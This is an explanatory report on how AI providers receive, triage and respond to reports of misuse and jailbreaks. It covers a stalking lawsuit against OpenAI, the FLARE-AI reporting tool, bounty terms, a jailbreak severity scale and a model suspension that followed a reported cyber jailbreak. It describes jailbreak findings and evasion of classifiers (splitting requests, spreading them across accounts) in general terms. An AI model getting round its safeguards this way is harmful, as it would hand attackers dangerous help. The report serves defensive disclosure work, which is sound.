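Incident databases collect cases from many companies, so they can alert a provider to a kind of misuse it hasn't yet noticed. But their entries need checking. For example, *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking and Harassment* (2026) is an entry in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", presents as fact that OpenAI failed to restrict a user despite repeated warnings, although the basis for this was a newly filed lawsuit.

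### A stalking victim's report to OpenAI

In that lawsuit, a woman suing as Jane Doe accuses OpenAI of failing to act on her report about her ex-boyfriend, a ChatGPT user. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), written by her lawyers, sets out her allegations. Doe doesn't have the man's chat logs, so her account of how he used ChatGPT is based mostly on documents he sent her and on emails with OpenAI that he copied to her.

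According to the complaint, the man had ChatGPT write dozens of documents that resembled clinical assessments of Doe, and he sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. On 28 August 2025 OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal the same day. A day later it told him the deactivation had been a mistake and restored his access. He then wrote to OpenAI's trust and safety team to demand the return of his paid subscription, and linked to one of the documents, which gave Doe's full name. The team replied with advice on logging in.

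On 13 November Doe emailed OpenAI's trust and safety and customer support addresses. She gave the man's name and email address and identified him as her stalker. She described a document that scored her 31.2 out of 120, listed the kinds of people who had received it, and said that ChatGPT was feeding his harassment and his delusions. She asked OpenAI to ban him permanently and offered further evidence. The next day someone from customer support replied that the report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing it.

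Doe alleges that she heard nothing more and that OpenAI left the account open. Over the next two months, according to the complaint, the man left her threatening voicemails and sent her and her family a message, encoded with ChatGPT, suggesting that she might be dead. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced charges including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and in April it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

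OpenAI gives a different date for when it learned of the problem. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports the company's position that it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. Doe sued the next day. The article doesn't explain how the April date fits with the November reply quoted in the complaint. In a statement in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it was reviewing the lawsuit and had suspended the relevant accounts, but didn't mention Doe's earlier report.

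In an emergency order on 13 April, a judge required OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI had mishandled the report.

Some of the evidence is also weaker than it first appears. Doe's lawyers cite two conversation titles from the man's account, "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Doe knew of them from a screenshot the man sent in late September, so they don't show what OpenAI's reviewer saw in August. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, suggests that the second title probably refers to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses, though it calls this guesswork. The post also objects that he had no chance to speak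 at the hearing that cut off his access. A provider that receives a victim's report also hears from one side first, as the judge did, but it can read the conversations themselves.

If the complaint quotes the emails correctly, Doe gave OpenAI enough information to find the account on the first day. The reply came from customer support, and it isn't clear whether anyone in trust and safety read her message. A provider can guard against this by assigning each report to an employee who can see any earlier flags and correspondence about the same account. In this case, that person would have seen Doe's email beside the August deactivation and the link the man himself had sent. The provider should also tell the reporter when it has finished handling the report, even if it can't reveal what it did to someone else's account.

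### Standard reports and safe harbour

Most proposals for better reporting concern flaws and the researchers who find them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls on AI companies to adopt three practices from software security: standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect researchers, and a shared system for distributing reports. The paper, whose 34 authors come from AI research, security, law and policy, does not test these proposals.

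According to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper, a standard report would identify the system, the time, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. It would also include tags to help the provider set priorities. For flaws in a model's answers, the researcher should add how often the harmful answer appears. A jailbreak that worked once in 100 attempts is a different problem from one that worked 90 times, and a single screenshot doesn't show which one the researcher found.

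A disclosure programme is a published policy and a place to send reports. Longpre and Appel want researchers to be able to report anonymously and still answer questions while the provider reproduces and fixes the flaw. They note that many companies offer only an email address, which doesn't support this. They also want programmes to accept reports of other safety problems as well as security flaws. Companies that include AI in their bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, often leave these other problems out.

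Researchers also need legal protection. A provider's terms may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection and, read broadly, either ban could cover ordinary safety research. A safe harbour is a provider's promise not to punish or sue researchers who test its system in good faith. Longpre and Appel propose that a provider promise to take no legal action unless it has evidence that a researcher broke its rules for testing. Such rules make it harder for attackers to pose as researchers. Anthropic's bug bounty, for example, excludes people on sanctions lists and requires participants to obey the law.

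A provider that has promised not to sue a researcher may still suspend her account before anyone reads her report, because a classifier may wrongly flag her tests as an attack. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays for jailbreaks related to biological weapons, deals with this by giving accepted participants separate, free access to its latest model and classifiers for authorised testing. Researchers outside such a programme would need the safe harbour to cover suspensions as well as lawsuits.

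Longpre and Appel propose shared distribution because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others. They want a coordination centre to receive reports and pass them to every affected developer, hosting service and app maker. The centre would also inform government agencies and, after a delay, the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and handle companies' requests for more time.

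### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

A year later, several of the same researchers built a tool to do part of this, which they describe in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Before designing it, they compared 12 existing reporting systems, including forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forms from security organisations, public incident databases, and an OECD framework that some governments use internally. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Security researchers among the experts tried early versions of the tool by reporting real flaws they had found.

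The study identified five problems:

- Reporting channels are hard to find, and so are their rules. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports at all. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.
- It is often unclear which flaws a system accepts, and different systems classify them in incompatible ways. Google, for instance, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme.
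- Forms ask for very different amounts of information, from 7 fields on one OpenAI form to 53 on one run by MITRE, a US research organisation. Most ask for little more than the model's name. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the location, and whether the person used a website, an API or another company's product.
- Reports tend to stay where people send them. Eight of the 12 systems had some process for sharing reports, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers pass them to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
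- Few systems give guidance on child sexual abuse material, though merely possessing or submitting it as evidence may be a crime. The study's comparison credits only the AI Incident Database with such guidance, although Google does direct people to a separate form for illegal content.

Some of these details, including Anthropic's HackerOne programme, have changed since the researchers examined most of the forms in 2025.

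The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the answers to the first two questions determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, and the longest version has about 30.

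Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' chatbots but hasn't yet caused harm. Because an attacker could use it, the FLARE-AI form includes questions about what access the attacker would need and what they could achieve. After she names the chatbots, the form shows her the policies the jailbreak may violate, then suggests recipients, including the three developers. She chooses which of them will get the report. The software produces it in a standard format that the recipients' systems can read. She can also download the report and send it herself, in which case FLARE-AI stores nothing.

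In the consultation, people who send reports wanted a short form, while the developers who receive them wanted enough detail to find the fault. The researchers compromised by requiring little information and showing further questions only where they apply. They also added an "unknown" option for people who can't tell which model they used, and made contact details optional. They changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original could suggest that the reporter was admitting to wrongdoing.

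One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the repair of software vulnerabilities since 1988. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the centre's staff review a report from FLARE-AI and, if it merits action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, a public reference that ensures everyone discussing it means the same flaw.

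FLARE-AI's benefits remain largely untested. When Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced its release on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. The trial sessions helped the researchers find confusing questions, but nobody has measured whether the tool leads more people to report flaws or helps companies fix them sooner. A shorter form could plausibly bring in more reports, including poor ones, and sending each to many recipients would multiply the work of checking them. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers might abuse the distribution system or seek out information about unfixed flaws.

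The tool is less suited to reports like Doe's. Most of the experts consulted came from universities, AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and none of the organisations on the list specialises in helping victims of stalking or fraud. The researchers checked existing forms for nearly 30 kinds of information, such as the affected system and the severity of the harm, but not for the identity of the person misusing the system. Doe could have described her ex-boyfriend's conduct in a free-text box, but a report that names a private individual should not go to public databases. Providers that adopt FLARE-AI will still need a private form for victims.

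### The dispute over bounties and confidentiality

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer bounties for jailbreaks that extract information about weapons of mass destruction. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which restricts what they may reveal. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that these agreements are far too broad. Barton-Cooper has found several serious jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for OpenAI and others. Both know the system well, and both would benefit from some of the changes they propose.

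OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the most powerful jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, yet it isn't clear that a participant may warn the other companies. They also object that providers grade the submissions themselves. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, and sets the amount using an internal rubric. A provider that wants to advertise strong safeguards has a reason to grade low, and a researcher who can't see the rubric can't tell whether a grade is too low.

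People who report a flaw outside a bounty program may get no useful answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, so he couldn't judge when publishing would be safe, though the company may have fixed the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that there is nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak outside the bounties. That may be slightly too strong, because in 2024 Anthropic invited anyone with a model safety concern to write to a dedicated address, although having an address doesn't guarantee a reply.

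Fear of lawsuits may help explain the silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the records could help someone prove negligence. Doe's lawyers used OpenAI's reply to her this way. But she also had a copy of her own report, so she would have had evidence even if OpenAI had ignored it.

Where Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta have vulnerability disclosure programmes, they exclude jailbreaks, so a safe harbour written for those programmes may not protect someone testing one. Google's reason is that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers people to report them through its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could mark an answer as unsafe or complete a form about illegal content, but neither option let them describe the jailbreak method. They got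 no acknowledgement after marking an answer, and the form came with a warning that Google might take no action.

They also dispute that repairs must take long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Other cases give each side some support. Anthropic blocked the technique that Amazon reported, but the UK AI Security Institute kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A company may therefore be able to stop one technique quickly even though making its models generally resistant takes years. In the meantime, it needs the details of each technique, which users can't provide through a thumbs-down button.

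Anthropic itself treats biology and cybersecurity very differently. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 when it restored access to the model, and published a draft scale for rating their severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programme's terms, which differ from the biology bounty's in almost every respect:

| | Biology bounty | Fable 5 cyber programme |
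|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | None |
| NDA | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the researcher has agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Telling other affected companies | Not clearly allowed | Expressly allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. The US government was behind Fable 5's suspension, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to show that it could handle such reports openly.

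There are also safety reasons to be stricter about biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a powerful jailbreak before it is fixed could help someone cause serious harm. Even after one company fixes it, the technique may still work on another company's model, and nobody can recall instructions for a weapon once they have spread. Anthropic's NDA also protects the harmful biology questions the company gives participants. These reasons justify keeping the prompts and answers secret, but they don't justify stopping a researcher from privately warning other affected companies, which need the information to protect their own models. They are also weak grounds for permanently barring her from saying, in general terms, that she found a universal jailbreak and that Anthropic fixed it.

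Strict terms can make leaks more likely if they drive researchers away. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, objected to its NDA, and one who was interested in the work was reluctant to sign. Some people who find jailbreaks already publish them on social media. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that, without a legitimate and well-paid channel, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market. The cyber programme is easy to join but doesn't pay, so it only partly reduces the temptation to sell.

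Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that covers full prompts and harmful answers but lets researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. The NDA would also let researchers inform governments and other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want bounties to stay open all year, and providers to publish their grading rubrics and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Eventually, they would like an outside organisation to receive and grade the reports and coordinate repairs, with participating companies paying the rewards. Independent appeals have a small precedent. Longpre and colleagues report that an independent panel mediated disputes over participants' flaw reports at a public AI testing event held during DEF CON 32, a hacking conference.

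## Checking and ranking the reports that come in

A provider that makes reporting easier will also receive more duplicates, misunderstandings and complaints about things its rules allow. Triage means sorting reports by credibility and urgency before anyone acts on them. Reports about flaws and reports about people need different procedures, because staff can test a reported flaw by trying to reproduce it but can't check a report about a person that way.

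### Handling a report about a flaw

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a think tank in Washington, proposes a standing process in which US agencies would take in reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and judge their severity. A provider needs similar steps, along with some that only it can take because it holds the logs and controls the model:

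1. Acknowledge the report and name the person handling it.
2. Reproduce the flaw on the version and product the reporter used, then try variants.
3. Compare the result with what people can already get from other models and tools.
4. Search the logs for other accounts using the same flaw.
5. Score the severity.
6. Set a deadline for the repair.
7. Fix the flaw, and test the fix against the variants as well as the original.
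8. Tell the reporter the result and how to dispute it.

A failed attempt to reproduce a flaw proves little, because a model's answers vary. Suppose a jailbreak works on 5 per cent of attempts. If staff try it ten times, there is a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) that every attempt fails and they wrongly close the report. They would need 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker with a script could make that many attempts in minutes, so a jailbreak that works only 5 per cent of the time is still serious.

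The comparison with other tools shows how much a jailbreak helps an attacker and whether other models have the same flaw. If a weaker model gives the same answer when asked plainly, the jailbreak has broken a rule but given an attacker very little. If the other model refuses at first but answers when given the same jailbreak, both models share the flaw, and the other model's developer needs to know. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement for sharing such findings since March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*.

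Staff should search the logs as soon as they know what to look for, before the provider deletes the older text. The results will include the reporter's own tests and probably those of other researchers, so staff should read an account's record before treating a match as misuse. Finding no matches is only weak evidence that attackers haven't used the jailbreak, since they may have worded it differently.

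Providers currently choose their own deadlines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies listen to Gleave's testers but dispute how severe the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks immediately "upon confirmation of severity", and it is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The promise doesn't limit how long confirmation may take. A deadline that runs from the day the report arrives would also cover the time spent on confirmation, and the provider could meet it with a temporary measure, such as a stricter classifier threshold, while it works on a better repair.

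### Handling a report about a person

If someone reports that a named man is using a chatbot for harassment, staff cannot reproduce the problem, so they have to compare the report with the account's record. The reporter may be mistaken, for instance if she assumes that a threatening letter came from ChatGPT because it is fluent. Some reporters will lie. A man might report his former partner to get her account closed, or a business might report a competitor, and either could forge a screenshot in a few minutes.

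Checking a report begins with finding the account and searching it for the exact words the victim received. Distinctive wording helps most. In the invented case of Daniel and the retired teacher, thousands of accounts may have translated "I hope you slept well", but very few will have drafted a letter about an "account activation fee" for that particular trading platform.

An exact match doesn't prove that the account belongs to the swindler, because victims also paste suspicious messages into chatbots to ask whether they are genuine. The account is probably the swindler's if the letter first appears as the model's answer the day before the teacher received it, but it may be the teacher's if the letter appears in a user's prompt the day after. Staff should therefore read the surrounding conversations and check earlier flags before reaching a conclusion. Finding no match doesn't clear the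 accused, since he may have edited the text or used another company's model, or the provider may have deleted the record.

Reports need separate ratings for urgency and credibility. Someone should immediately read a report that a man plans to attack a named woman tonight, even without supporting evidence, while a well-documented report of spam can wait until morning. A single combined score could put both in the middle of the queue. Jane Doe's report to OpenAI, if her complaint describes it accurately, would have rated high on both urgency and credibility.

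Staff also shouldn't send the accused user a copy of the report, since it could tell a stalker who complained.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The industry has begun to develop common severity scores for flaws. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

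Staff score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available models or tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
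| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that takes an expert in prompting a week to carry out but produces work that impresses professional hackers would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If only one in ten of the model's suggested attacks works, the attacker needs enough expertise to recognise which one.

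Staff add the four scores to get an initial level. If the capability gain is zero, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, the highest level. It rates a harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, as CJS-0.

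Staff may raise the initial level if they think the calculation understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, the provider has no quick way to fix the flaw, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another one.

Staff need discretion because adding the scores can hide important differences. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis. The first might have revealed an unknown vulnerability in software that runs on millions of computers, while the second gives attackers only modest help. Under the draft, staff could raise the level of the first, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

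The ban on lowering a level limits one way for a provider to play down a problem, but a provider can still score the axes too low in the first place. A low score for capability gain matters most, because a zero on that axis ends the assessment.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. The vulnerability became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. It scored 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws, according to the paper *Log4shell*.

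Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find Log4Shell in early December 2021, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been extremely valuable to an attacker. A jailbreak that produces exactly the same output today has zero capability gain and is rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell. CJS measures what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing means of finding a flaw. Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10, because CVSS measures the severity of the flaw itself.

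A CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools that staff used for comparison. A provider may also need to rescore open reports when a competitor releases a stronger model. Including other companies' models in the baseline creates an awkward incentive, because a dangerous ability that several companies have released stops counting as a gain for any of them. Each company can then correctly say that blocking it alone would achieve little.

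### Who does the grading

Under the draft, the company that built the model still decides how badly its safeguards failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS effort and want other developers to join. They propose independent appeals, in which a provider could overrule an expert only with its leadership's approval and would have to include such decisions in published statistics. A company that habitually rated failures as less severe than they were would then harm its reputation.

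Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article from July 2026, objects to companies owning the scale on which others judge their models. The author would prefer a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit, to own it. The author is also a founding member of OWASP's own effort to score AI vulnerabilities.

The article's stronger criticism comes from the history of CVSS. For years, US federal agencies based their repair deadlines largely on CVSS scores, which don't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The government has since replaced those deadlines with a method that includes such facts. CJS similarly has no axis for whether attackers are already using a jailbreak, which is one reason a provider should search its logs before settling on a level. It also has no axis for where the model is running,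 although the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems than in one that answers customers' questions.

Other scales use different criteria. CNAS would consider whether a jailbreak still works when the model is carrying out a long task by itself. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for AI flaws, describes a score from 0 to 10 in which the shares of tested vendors and models affected together make up 40 per cent. A jailbreak that works on every model tested therefore gets 4 points for that alone, however dangerous or harmless the answers are. On the CJS scale, a finding that many models can do the same thing tends to lower the score. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding which reports to send to the whole industry, and CJS for deciding whether to withdraw one model.

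In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). A common scale from an industry body would make ratings easier to compare, but it would not make the graders independent.

### The suspension of Fable 5

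The CJS scale grew out of a dispute over a single report. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic saying the company had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

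Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon reported the finding to the US government on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Nolan (2026) explains in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative, because an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

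Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to Axios's source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call. Nolan reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

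The two sides describe that Friday differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Amodei reportedly argued that the bypass was narrow and didn't defeat the safeguards as a whole. CNAS quotes Anthropic as saying the government had given it only "verbal evidence". If so, Anthropic refused to withdraw the model when it couldn't yet fully check the finding. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by repairing the flaw or pausing access.

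Semafor also reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it couldn't establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations. A search of the logs from only the three days since release might have helped settle whether the group had used it, but Anthropic's published account doesn't mention one.

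### How serious was the finding?

Anthropic's main argument was about how much capability the bypass added. It gave Amazon's tasks to less capable models, and several found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only requests in Fable 5's safety margin, which are probably harmless.

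Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, agreed. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked her to review Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the vulnerabilities were either already public or ones the researchers had planted. She considers the requests ordinary defensive work and denies that the researchers bypassed the safeguards. She writes that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defenders.

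More than a hundred security experts called on the government to rescind the order, according to Techzine. Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the report, so the signatures are good evidence that defenders valued the models but little evidence about the finding itself.

The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but not as strong about what someone else might have obtained by the same method. Weaker models can be expected to find vulnerabilities that are already public, while the government was concerned about abilities that only a model at Mythos's level had. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because they didn't reach that level. To address this concern, testers would have had to apply variants of the technique to much harder problems and see whether Fable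 5 solved any that other models couldn't. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement describes only the comparison on Amazon's examples.

The demonstration that Amazon obtained also doesn't fit well with the description of the finding as routine. Under the categories Anthropic published in July, exploit development is high-risk work that Fable 5's classifiers should block, even though security professionals do it every day. The demonstration may have been harmless in context, and it added nothing to what other models could do, but it was closer to the boundary than the list of vulnerabilities.

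### The repair and the return

Anthropic worked with the government on the classifier that now blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also produces more false positives in routine coding, which is roughly the drawback Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic hasn't published how many more, so it is hard to tell whether the fix was worth it. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

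On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. The group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the suspension.

Anthropic then promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share its fixes so that the government can test them. If these arrangements had existed in June, CAISI could have reproduced Amazon's finding and discussed it with Anthropic's staff before anyone had to decide about withdrawal.

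### When a report bypasses the provider

A report is usually checked before it reaches people with the power to shut a model down, but Amazon's reached them before Anthropic had finished checking it. The government acted within about a day, and Anthropic published its comparison with other models 18 days later. Neither Axios nor Nolan describes the government testing the finding before it issued the order.

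A provider can't stop others from taking a report to the government, and sometimes doing so is right. xAI sent only an automated reply when Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak, and a researcher in that position may reasonably want to tell someone who can demand an answer. Companies that host a model also have their own customers to protect. Problems arise when the government hears first and the provider can't examine the evidence. The outside organisation that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would notify the affected companies and the government at the same time, so the provider could start reproducing the flaw while officials consider whether the matter can wait.

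To prepare for cases where this doesn't happen, the provider should have someone with authority available at any hour to ask officials for the model version, the prompts and the answers. That person should also be able to offer a temporary restriction while staff investigate, without conceding that the report is right. Nobody knows whether a partial restriction would have satisfied the White House in June, but the remark from the government's side about a repair or pause suggests that it might have.

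Heavy penalties could also discourage disclosure. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might make AI companies less open with the government about their models. A provider that expects a report of a minor flaw to lead to a shutdown has a reason not to disclose the next one.

An agreed severity scale would have made the dispute more precise. Anthropic was describing the jailbreak's breadth when it called it narrow, while the government was mainly describing capability gain when it called it a threat to national security. A narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous. If Anthropic's comparison was correct and complete, the capability gain was zero and the finding was CJS-0. If the same method could have unlocked abilities found only in Mythos, the score might have been high. The two sides could have identified an experiment to decide between these possibilities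 and asked CAISI to run it.

Anthropic's representatives told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple, apparently to show that it was unimportant. On the CJS scale, this argument would also have looked weak, because simplicity raises the scores for ease of weaponisation and discoverability. Simplicity is reassuring only if the capability gain is zero, so Anthropic's case depended on the comparison with other models.

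Even with a scale, the evidence would still have been missing, and the government could still have acted without it. Anthropic and the administration, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier that year, would still have distrusted each other. Even if they had agreed on a score, officials would have had to decide how to respond. Anthropic has promised immediate action only for the most severe jailbreaks, and CNAS recommends matching the response to the risk but doesn't specify a response for each score. Two governments could therefore agree that a jailbreak is CJS-2, and one might ask for a repair within a month while the other orders the model offline.

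## Choosing between blocks, rate limits, restricted access and withdrawal

Once staff have judged how serious a case is, they have to choose a response. A provider can do a lot without closing an account, but occasionally it has to withdraw the model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the options into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people use the model, restricting its features, restricting what people may use it for, and shutting it down. The grouping draws heavily on a list that Shevlane and colleagues published earlier that year. The paper is about catastrophes that might kill millions of people, and it recommends that developers combine the tools to suit each threat.

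Providers now also use most of these tools against ordinary fraud and harassment, and have made the tools more selective. A company can send one request to a weaker model and answer the user's next request normally, or relax its refusals for a security professional whose identity it has checked. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically match the response to the threat. They may change or block an answer, end the session or, in severe cases, contact the police.

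| Control | Harm it suits | Cost to harmless users | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Rule-breaking by people who didn't know the rule | Worry, and perhaps fewer legitimate questions | A correction is enough |
| Blocking one request | Harm that a single answer could cause | A lost answer, again and again for people whose work resembles misuse | Immediate |
| Weaker model | Work where only the strongest model would help an attacker much | A worse answer | Immediate |
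| Rate limit | Spam, fraud, distillation and other harm that needs volume | Delays for heavy users | Immediate |
| Switching off a feature | Harm that depends on one function | Everyone loses the function | Quick, once a repair works |
| Identity check or vetted access | Repeat offenders, and technical work whose purpose is unclear from the text | Delay, less privacy, and exclusion of people who can't qualify | Access can return quickly, but the user has already handed over personal data |
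| Limit on a deployer | Misuse by some of a business's end users | The business and its other customers may lose service | Quick in software, though customers may have left |
| Withdrawal | Severe harm that narrower controls can't stop | Everyone loses the model, and products built on it may fail | Technically quick, but often slow in practice |

### Warnings, blocks and weaker models

A warning tells the user which rule they appear to have broken but does not restrict their access. It might have been enough for many of the ordinary campaigners whom Anthropic found breaking its election rules in 2024. But a warning also shows a fraudster that the provider has noticed him, and he may then change his wording or open another account. Staff who are still tracing a network of accounts so have a good reason not to warn any of its users.

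When a provider blocks a request, the model or a classifier stops one answer and the account stays open. Blocking suits requests for weapon instructions, because a single answer could be enough to enable harm. But the user can try again, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that people can evade some classifiers by splitting a request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it across accounts.

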